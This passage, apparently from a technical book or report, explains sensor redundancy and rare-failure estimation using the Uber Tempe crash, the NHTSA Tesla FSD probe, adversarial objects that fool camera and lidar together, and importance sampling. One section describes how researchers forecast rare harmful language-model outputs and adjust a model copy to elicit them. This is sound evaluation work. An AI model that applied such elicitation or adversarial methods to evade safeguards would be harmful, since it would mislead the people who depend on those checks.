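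Sensors can also fail together without any single event disabling both. Suppose a car drives in fog 1 per cent of the time, and each of its two sensors misses one target in 10,000 in clear weather and 9 per cent of targets in fog. Each sensor still misses only about one target in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, about 0.8 per cent of targets in fog are missed by both sensors, or 81 in a million over all driving. A test that reported only each sensor's average miss rate would not show how often both miss the same target.

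If one of the two is replaced with a sensor that misses one target in 1,000 in any weather, the rate at which both miss the same target returns to about one in a million. The rate improves because fog doesn't affect the new sensor, even though it is no more accurate on average than the one it replaces and misses ten times as many targets in clear weather.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Good sensors are of little use if the software mishandles their readings. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car running Uber software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the software's conclusions second by second.

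| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
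| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The label supplied a likely goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

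Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Calculating speed and direction takes at least two positions, and each new label left the software with only one. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

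The software never used the label "pedestrian", which might have helped. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

The car had time to stop. Uber limited its software to braking at 7 metres per second squared and to increasing that deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop. At that speed it covers the distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before it would reach the woman. Radar had detected her 3.5 seconds before that deadline. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so the other sensors had provided the early warning that justifies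 their cost.

The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent it within its braking limits. It then waited one second before responding, a delay called action suppression that Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

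The operator was the last safeguard, but she was looking down for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Another safeguard, the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, turned off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumed that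 the sensors worked perfectly, but even a less reliable second system would have been better than none.

This failure came more from a gap in the design than from a rare input. A person pushing a bicycle at night has an unusual outline, which may explain the changing labels, but people cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A tracker that kept her earlier positions could have predicted that she was about to enter the lane, whatever label it gave her. After the crash, Uber made three changes, none of which required a better sensor. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, made the car brake hard even when braking can only reduce the impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking available.

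### A camera-only system and its monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which drives under a human's supervision, relies by contrast only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. US regulators are investigating whether this monitor works.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The case is based on nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and the agency is examining six more incidents that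 may be related.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave a warning only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning that comes too late for the driver to stop is almost as bad as none. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 118 metres to stop, so the warning has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need longer.

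The monitor has to detect poor visibility, presumably from the same camera images that FSD uses to drive, so a bad image could make both fail. An image that direct sun has turned almost white is easy to recognise as bad. A thin haze that hides a grey lorry but leaves the lane markings visible is harder to detect, because the image may look much like one of an empty road. A radar echo would reveal the lorry, but a camera-only car has no comparable check.

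Tesla began to update the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA says its concerns extend to the updated version.

Tesla has been more confident in public. In April 2025 it said that "direct photon-counting", its new way of processing the cameras' raw light readings, eliminates the glare problem. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that the system "can operate in all conditions". Newsday reported that Musk has also dismissed lidar as unnecessary. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News's request for comment when the agency escalated the case.

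In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more evidence, including how often the monitor catches poor visibility, misses it or gives a false warning. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Uber's engineers had faced the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards.

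In the letter, the agency singles out an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall.

The allegations are serious but unproven, and they don't establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. It's also hard to tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher, and the agency has asked for monthly mileage to compare with the crash count. In Tempe, Uber's sensors detected the woman but its software mishandled the information, whereas Tesla's cameras allegedly lost sight of the road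 without the monitor detecting it.

### Blurred cameras and missing radar points

Researchers can test how much protection a second sensor gives by degrading one sensor's data in recorded drives and measuring the effect, because real crashes are too few and too varied to show it. Zhou and colleagues used this method in October 2026 with five camera-radar systems and nuScenes, a public collection of drives with synchronised camera, radar and lidar recordings. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances.

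The researchers blurred or distorted the camera images in eight ways. They removed radar points, added false ones or put errors in the measured distances. They degraded only one sensor at a time, so the other always supplied good data.

They call all of these changes attacks, but did not design them to defeat a particular model. Some of the blur imitates dust or dirt on a lens. The test is therefore at least as useful for measuring performance in bad conditions as for measuring resistance to attacks. An attacker who tailored the changes to the model could probably do more damage.

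The table shows the change in mean average precision for the two object detectors and the change in average distance error for the other three systems. Mean average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and adds fewer false ones. The columns cover the heaviest Gaussian blur, the removal of 70 per cent of the radar points, and distance errors of 200 per cent in the radar data.

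| System | Camera blurred | Radar points removed | Radar distances wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (score) | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| CRN (score) | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA (error) | +130% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (error) | +417% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN (error) | +96% | +2% | +17% |

Damage to the camera data was far more harmful in every system. Milder damage was often enough. The lightest vertical motion blur lowered RADIANT's score by 20 per cent and CRN's by 14, and it raised Cam&mmWave's distance error by 251 per cent. (The last figure is the worst case. DORN's error roughly doubled, and RC-PDA's rose by less than half.)

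The object detector CRN scored higher than RADIANT both on clean images (0.473 to 0.363) and under the heaviest Gaussian blur (0.353 to 0.272). But the blur reduced both scores by about a quarter, so CRN's more elaborate way of combining the sensors made it more accurate without making it proportionally less dependent on the camera. Two systems are too few to establish a general pattern.

The loss of a quarter may also understate the danger. Under heavy blur of almost every type, scores stopped falling at about 0.27 for RADIANT and 0.35 for CRN. The researchers altered only the front camera's images, but cars in nuScenes have six cameras facing different directions. If the score covers objects all around the car, the systems may have missed most of the objects in front while still detecting those recorded by the other five cameras. Separate scores for the front view would show whether this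 happened.

The small effect of radar damage offers limited reassurance, because these systems come fairly close to ignoring their radar, and a system that ignored it completely would be perfectly robust to radar attacks. When the researchers added 10 per cent more radar points, all of them false, both object detectors scored slightly higher, which suggests that small changes in the radar data hardly matter.

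Zhou and colleagues give a reason for this. Object detectors of this kind commonly pick out possible objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar readings that match one of them. This removes false echoes efficiently, but if fog hides a lorry from the camera, the software may also discard the radar's echo from the lorry. Like the rule that requires both sensors to agree, this method reduces false alarms but provides little protection against misses. A car with two sensors can therefore have almost none of the redundancy expected from the arithmetic.

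The results do not show which stage of fusion is safest. Only one of the five systems, DORN, uses late fusion, and the researchers could not test early fusion because the early-fusion systems they found were not open source. Other differences between the five systems could easily matter more than the stage at which they combine the data.

### One object that defeats two sensors

Fusion is supposed to stop attackers because they would have to fool every sensor at once. A sticker can change how an object looks to a camera but hardly affects lidar, which measures its shape. Many researchers therefore recommended fusion as a general defence, assuming that at least one sensor would remain reliable. Cao and colleagues tested that assumption in 2021 and found that a single specially made object placed on the road could go undetected by both camera and lidar.

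One study tested the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, with three types of adversarial object in 100 recorded driving scenes each. The software missed the objects more than 90 per cent of the time. Objects made to defeat one fusion method also defeated others about 75 per cent of the time.

The physical tests were more limited. With a real lidar mounted on a car, a printed object went undetected in 107 of 108 frames. The researchers tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature scene, where the object evaded both sensors at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 randomly chosen positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary cone.

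These results show that combining different sensors does not make such an attack impossible. They don't show how current commercial cars would perform, because the software dates from 2021, the attackers had full knowledge of it, and the tests did not cover fusion that includes radar. Cao and colleagues argue that a separate emergency brake using radar or ultrasound would not remove the risk, since such brakes often fail to prevent crashes, and a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind. Even so, the attack would be harder if the attacker also had to defeat that brake.

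An attack of this kind raises the rate of joint misses far more than weather does. Suppose two sensors would both miss one obstacle in a million if their errors were independent. If one obstacle in 100,000 is an altered object that defeats both sensors 90 per cent of the time, the attack adds nine joint misses per million obstacles. Lowering the sensors' ordinary error rates would barely change that number, which depends on how many people choose to attack and how often they succeed.

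### Consistency checks

When one sensor fails, it will often disagree with another, and software can look for such disagreements. Zhou and colleagues propose several remedies based on this idea but have not tested them. For distances, they suggest measuring the disagreement as

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r),

where d_c and d_r are the distances according to the camera and the radar, and σ_c and σ_r are the uncertainties of those estimates. (Their version adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

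On a clear day, the camera might place a lorry at 52 metres, give or take 4, and the radar at 50, give or take 1. The 2-metre gap is 0.4 times their combined margin of 5, which is unremarkable. In fog, the camera might estimate 80 metres, give or take 8, while the radar still reads 50. The gap is now 3.3 times the combined margin, and the software can treat the scene as suspect without identifying whether fog, dirt or an attacker is responsible.

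The check shows that at least one sensor is wrong, but not which one. It also fails when the sensors make the same mistake. If an object like the one Cao and colleagues made causes both the camera and the lidar to report an empty road, the software has no distances to compare, and the check finds nothing unusual.

Comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction based on earlier readings can help identify the faulty sensor. If the lorry was 70 metres away a second ago and the car is approaching it at 20 metres a second, it should now be 50 metres away. The radar's reading fits this prediction, but the camera's does not. This method works well against sudden glare or an attack that begins abruptly. It is weaker when fog thickens slowly, because the earlier estimates may already be wrong, and it cannot help with an object that no sensor has ever detected. It also requires software that keeps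 its tracking history, which Uber's did not.

### Weighting sensors by reliability

Software can also rely more on whichever sensor seems more trustworthy at the moment. A standard method weights each estimate by 1/σ², so that uncertain readings count for less. In the fog example, the camera's weight is

(1/8²) / (1/8² + 1/1²) = 1/65,

or about 1.5 per cent. The combined distance is 50.5 metres, close to the radar's correct value. A simple average would have given 65.

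The same method can make an attack worse. If an attacker makes the camera report 80 metres with an uncertainty of only 0.5, the camera's weight rises to 80 per cent and the combined distance to 74 metres. Attacks on CLIP also often raised its confidence. Reliability weighting suits natural conditions, which tend to make readings visibly worse, provided that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. Against an attacker, the software also needs a consistency check, and it shouldn't use a sensor's own confidence to decide which reading is right when sensors disagree.

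| Remedy | Fog, glare or dirt | Attack on one sensor | Attack on all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Helps if the conditions affect the sensors differently | Helps, but may not identify the faulty sensor | Fails if the false readings agree |
| Comparison with earlier frames | Helps with sudden changes | Helps if the attack begins suddenly | Helps only if a sensor detected the object earlier |
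| Reliability weighting | Helps if uncertainty rises as readings get worse | Can backfire if the false reading looks certain | Little help |
| Safe fallback | Helps if a trigger comes in time | Helps, but attackers can trigger it deliberately | No help without a trigger |

These judgements follow from how the remedies work, and experiments could overturn some of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing such defences at moderate as well as severe levels of damage, and on kinds of damage absent from their training. They also want researchers to report whether the system relies less on the faulty sensor, since overall accuracy can hide a failure to do so.

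### Falling back safely

A fallback is the action a system takes when it detects that its perception of the scene may be unreliable. It may switch to the remaining sensor, slow down, stop or hand control to a person. A fallback can limit the harm from both bad weather and attacks, because the right response is often the same for both.

Triggering the fallback at the right moment is difficult. Suppose a car compares its sensors ten times a second, and the check gives a false warning once in 10,000 comparisons. The car makes 36,000 comparisons an hour, so it would fall back without cause 3.6 times an hour. Requiring the disagreement to last for a second would remove many of these false triggers but use up time the car may need, as Uber's one-second delay did.

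Handing control to a person is the simplest fallback, and both Uber and Tesla relied on it. It works only if the person is watching or gets a warning early enough to act. Uber's operator got an alarm a fifth of a second before impact, and the drivers in the Tesla crashes allegedly got theirs too late or not at all.

When a car's sensors disagree or an object's label keeps changing, the car can slow down a little instead of stopping, which makes false triggers less disruptive. Within the braking limits that Uber set, a car needs 41 metres to stop from 44 mph but only about 22 metres from 30 mph. In Tempe, about 22 metres remained when the software finally detected that the car was going to hit the woman. If the car had slowed to 30 mph while the software was still changing her label, and had then braked at once, it could have stopped at about the point where it hit her.

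## Estimating how often rare failures happen

The calculations for paired sensors started from known miss rates, such as one target in 1,000. A finished system may need a far lower rate, which takes a great deal of evidence to establish. A developer who claims that a detector "fails less than once in a hundred million uses" can cite a long record of real use or simulations that concentrate on dangerous situations. Either can show how often ordinary conditions will cause a failure, but not how often an attacker could cause one.

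### What a clean record supports

Suppose a detector fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A tester who has seen n clean uses can rule out any value of p that would have made such a record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent, the largest value that remains is given by

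e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand uses without a failure support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. To claim a rate below one in a hundred million at the same confidence, a tester needs about 300 million uses without a failure.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

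That is the most favourable case, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To have a 90 per cent chance, a fleet would need to be about 28 times safer than human drivers.

Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. The margin of error, as a share of the estimate, is about 1.96/√x after x failures, so an estimate within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

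### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. If nobody had died in those miles, the bound would be about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, no better than the human average. Waymo's main comparison counts crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault. It can't be used to compare death rates because it doesn't count deaths separately.

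The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have those crashes at a much lower rate than human drivers. Judging by Waymo's figures, its cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

The results for individual cities show how little a clean record can mean over a shorter distance. Waymo had no such crashes in three of its five cities, which it reports as a 100 per cent reduction in each. Applying the 3/n rule gives very different bounds:

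| City | Million miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles supports the claim that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of an equally clean record, so the data from that city alone can't rule out that Waymo's cars are worse.

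Common failures are much easier to measure. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study used only about 50 million miles, but at the robotaxis' rate that distance would include about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25 per cent.

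### Three assumptions behind the bound

The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If a detector's success depends mainly on the weather and the route, which barely change during a drive, a million video frames from 1,000 drives are closer to 1,000 trials than to a million. The bound is then about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

The system must also stay the same. Strictly, each software update restarts the count, because a change that fixes one error can introduce others. For example, hardening an ImageNet classifier corrected some of its errors but created more than twice as many new ones. A company that combines miles from several versions assumes that none of the updates made its cars worse.

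Finally, each kind of input must appear in the tests as often as it does in real use. A benchmark of hand-picked photographs fails this condition, and so does driving only where conditions are good. Suppose a detector fails once in every 100 uses in freezing fog, and freezing fog accounts for one use in 10,000. The fog alone causes one failure per million uses, but a billion failure-free tests in California would provide no evidence of it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation about Waymo's record, which comes entirely from urban roads the company had mapped beforehand.

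Detector failures are also hard to count because they can go unnoticed. A car crash is obvious, but a weapon scanner gives the same output when it misses a knife as when it scans an unarmed passenger. A million scans without a known miss support the bound on the failure rate only if someone checked what the passengers were carrying.

### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Engineers can run more trials in simulation than on the road, but if one run in 100 million fails, ordinary random simulation still needs about 100 million runs to produce one failure. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the difference.

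Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the system fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from n test runs is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each run has weight p/q. If the test makes a situation 500 times more common than it really is, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the test can produce every situation in which the system might really fail.

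For example, suppose low sun shines into a camera in one scene in 1,000, and the detector fails in 1 per cent of those scenes and never in others. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random simulations would probably produce no failures. An engineer instead puts low sun in half of the scenes:

| Scene | Real frequency | Test frequency | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
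| No low sun | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

About 50 of the 5,000 low-sun scenes now end in failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Random simulation would need about five million runs to produce as many failures.

In the same example, a single failure in the scenes without low sun would add 1.998/10,000 to the estimate and make it 21 times higher. Even if the detector never failed in those scenes, 5,000 clean runs would show only that its failure rate there is below about 6 in 10,000, a bound 60 times higher than the estimate. The low estimate is therefore trustworthy only if the engineer has good reason to believe that nearly all failures involve low sun.

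### Finding a failure is easier than measuring a rate

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested both tasks at DeepMind using a simulated driving program that failed if it hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that failed if it fell over. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for the researchers to learn what caused its falls by watching it.

The researchers instead used data from partly trained versions of the same system, which had fallen much more often. They trained a second network on those falls to predict which starting positions were dangerous, then used its predictions to choose which positions to test. The table shows how many attempts each task took. Estimates count as successful if they are within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

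| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

(The figures for finding a failure are medians over five versions of each system.)

The speed-up is much smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate must account for every kind that contributes much to the total. If the predictor misses one kind, the test rarely samples it. The estimate will then usually be too low, but occasionally it will be far too high because such a failure was sampled and given a large weight.

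The method depends on the finished system failing in roughly the same ways as its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues found that this held for their two systems. It may not hold for a detector whose developers have fixed every weakness they saw during training.

Better estimates also help developers choose between systems. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Guided testing identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

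### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to traffic. They built a simulation from recordings of real drivers, then trained some of the simulated cars to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in front of the car under test, at chosen moments. Because they knew how often real drivers make each move, they could calculate the weight of every crash.

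In one motorway simulation, the car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 tests in hostile traffic, compared with 1.58 in ten million in natural traffic. Each crash in hostile traffic therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a natural one. To estimate the natural rate to within 30 per cent, the researchers needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times.

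They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. By their calculation, natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, about 100,000 times as many.

In one of their failed attempts, the training method taught the simulated cars to cause more and more crashes but underestimated the natural crash rate. A tester who judged the method by the number of crashes it produced would have chosen the wrong version.

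The simulation varied the behaviour of other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not the weather. Its crash rate therefore leaves out failures caused by fog or glare. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather, which would require data on how often each condition occurs.

A newer test on commercial software lacked such data. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a self-driving truck while errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the truck never crashed. The researchers then trained two search methods on 1,000 simulations each. One produced crashes in 94.6 per cent of 300 further simulations, and the other in 3.1 per cent.

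Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The method that caused more crashes relied on errors that were much less likely under the researchers' assumptions, and it tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. Those assumptions describe the largest errors a safety requirement would allow, not errors measured on a real sensor, so even with correct weights, the result would be the crash rate of a hypothetical truck whose sensors only just met the requirement. The searches are still useful because they found crashes for engineers to study, while random testing found none.

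### Rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from small tests. A model's answers to the same request vary, so it may refuse a hundred times and then comply. The researchers calculated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests.

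They found that the growth often follows a regular pattern. If p is the probability that the most dangerous of n requests produces a harmful answer, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10^6 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore expect harmful answers after release even if testing had produced none.

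Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too rough to confirm a precise limit. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the test requests, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may break this assumption by adapting their requests to the model.

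Importance sampling can estimate the probability of much rarer events when the request is fixed. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of a language model until it produces the rare output more often. They sample answers from the copy and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Both probabilities are known exactly, which is rarely true of weather or traffic. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling in the tests that were easiest to verify, even after counting the computation used to adjust the copy. They used small models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the answers independently took so much computation.

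Another approach, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

For a car, the levels might be ever smaller distances from another vehicle. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, an event six steps away has a probability of one in a million. At each level, the tester discards the runs that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest, so thousands of runs can produce an estimate that would otherwise take millions. This requires a score that shows how close a run is to failure, and a detector that suddenly fails on an odd photograph may not provide one.

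Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting on a language model's internal activity. They note that earlier methods, which searched for inputs that trigger a rare output, often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The best method depended on how they weighted errors, and an older method that tended to overestimate beat their own when they penalised underestimates heavily. Such a penalty would be sensible for a missile-warning system, where an unjustified claim of safety could be disastrous.

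### What an adversarial search can establish

Testers can use adversarial search for two purposes, which are easy to confuse and may involve identical algorithms. One is to find situations in which a system would fail by accident, as in the traffic simulations. The other is to imitate an attacker and see whether a defence holds.

A successful search proves that a failure exists. To learn how much that failure contributes to the accident rate, the tester must also know how often the situation occurs and whether the search has missed others like it. A pattern of pixels calculated to hide a pistol has almost no chance of appearing naturally, so it adds practically nothing to the accident rate, yet an attacker could use it every day. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in practice.

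An unsuccessful search is weak evidence in either case, and it can't find a failure that the simulator can't produce. If the designers of the Thule radar had built a simulator, they would probably have included meteors but not the moon. Running it a billion times, with the best possible weights, would have given a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate that left out false alarms caused by the moon.

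Real use is the only test that includes artifacts nobody has modelled, but it is slow. Engineers can simulate the dangers they know about and also check operating records for surprises. If the records contain more failures than the simulation predicts, or failures of a new kind, the simulation is incomplete. The question of how much this evidence should count towards approving a detector belongs in its safety case.

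### Why a failure rate doesn't limit an attacker

Suppose a detector fails on one input in a billion and processes a million inputs a day. By chance, it will fail about once every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. Showing that the rate is that low would take three billion inputs without a failure, or more than eight years of operation.

An attacker who has found one failing input can reuse it, as in the test set attack, and cause 100 failures a day by submitting it 100 times. The developer's estimate of one failure per billion natural inputs is still correct, but it no longer predicts how often the system fails.

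Testing random natural inputs would take about a billion attempts to find the first failure, but a search that matched the 3,100-fold speed-up on the humanoid would take only about 320,000. Attackers can also calculate inputs that would never occur naturally, and the natural failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of those exist.

*SCARCE* (2026) proposes estimating a failure rate for a stated proportion of hostile users. If a fraction η of inputs comes from attackers, the overall rate is

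(1 − η) × natural rate + η × attackers' success rate.

Suppose attackers supply one input in a million and succeed half the time. The overall failure rate is then about one in two million, 500 times the natural rate, and the detector fails every two days instead of every 2.7 years. Making it ten times more reliable on natural inputs would hardly change that. If news of the weakness spread and attackers supplied one input in 10,000, the detector would fail 50 times a day.

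## Safety cases for high-stakes detectors

A low failure rate reassures a regulator or buyer only if they have good reason to expect it to hold in use. A safety case sets out that reasoning. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Natural artifacts and attacks require different arguments, even when the detector and the people it might harm are the same.

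### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case has four parts, which a simplified case for a school gun detector can illustrate:

- Claim: a false alert will not send armed police to a student.
- Argument: trained staff check every alert and cancel false ones before anyone calls the police.
- Evidence: in drills, staff finish checking within two minutes.
- Assumption: everyone who receives an alert also sees the cancellation.

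In Baltimore County, that assumption failed when the principal missed the cancellation. Writing the assumption down might have exposed the problem, because someone could then have tested whether people notice a cancellation on a phone. More evidence about how fast staff check alerts would not have exposed it.

### A natural-hazard case for a driverless shuttle

A hypothetical fleet of 20 driverless shuttles carries passengers around a town at up to 20 km/h. Each shuttle has a pedestrian detector that combines a camera with radar. Together, the shuttles encounter a pedestrian in their path about a million times a year.

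The safety goal "the shuttle will not hit anyone" is too vague to test. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, describes how engineers handle a similar goal for a factory robot by comparing its braking distance with its distance from the nearest obstacle. A shuttle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, gently enough for standing passengers, needs about 8 metres to stop. The developer can use this distance to make a testable claim that, in the stated operating conditions, the detector will miss a pedestrian 8 metres ahead no more than once in 10 million encounters, which for this fleet is one miss every ten years.

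The operating conditions specify the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which the shuttles may run. Within them, the developer lists triggering conditions, the term in the car-safety standard ISO 21448 for circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of a road sign that a network has never seen. The new sign is the triggering condition, the gap in the training data is the weakness, and the wrong label is the faulty output. If the sign means "stop" and the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", nothing dangerous happens. The developer therefore has to work out how each error affects what the vehicle does.

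The next step is to estimate how often each condition occurs and how often the detector fails in it. The figures here are invented:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per 100 million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
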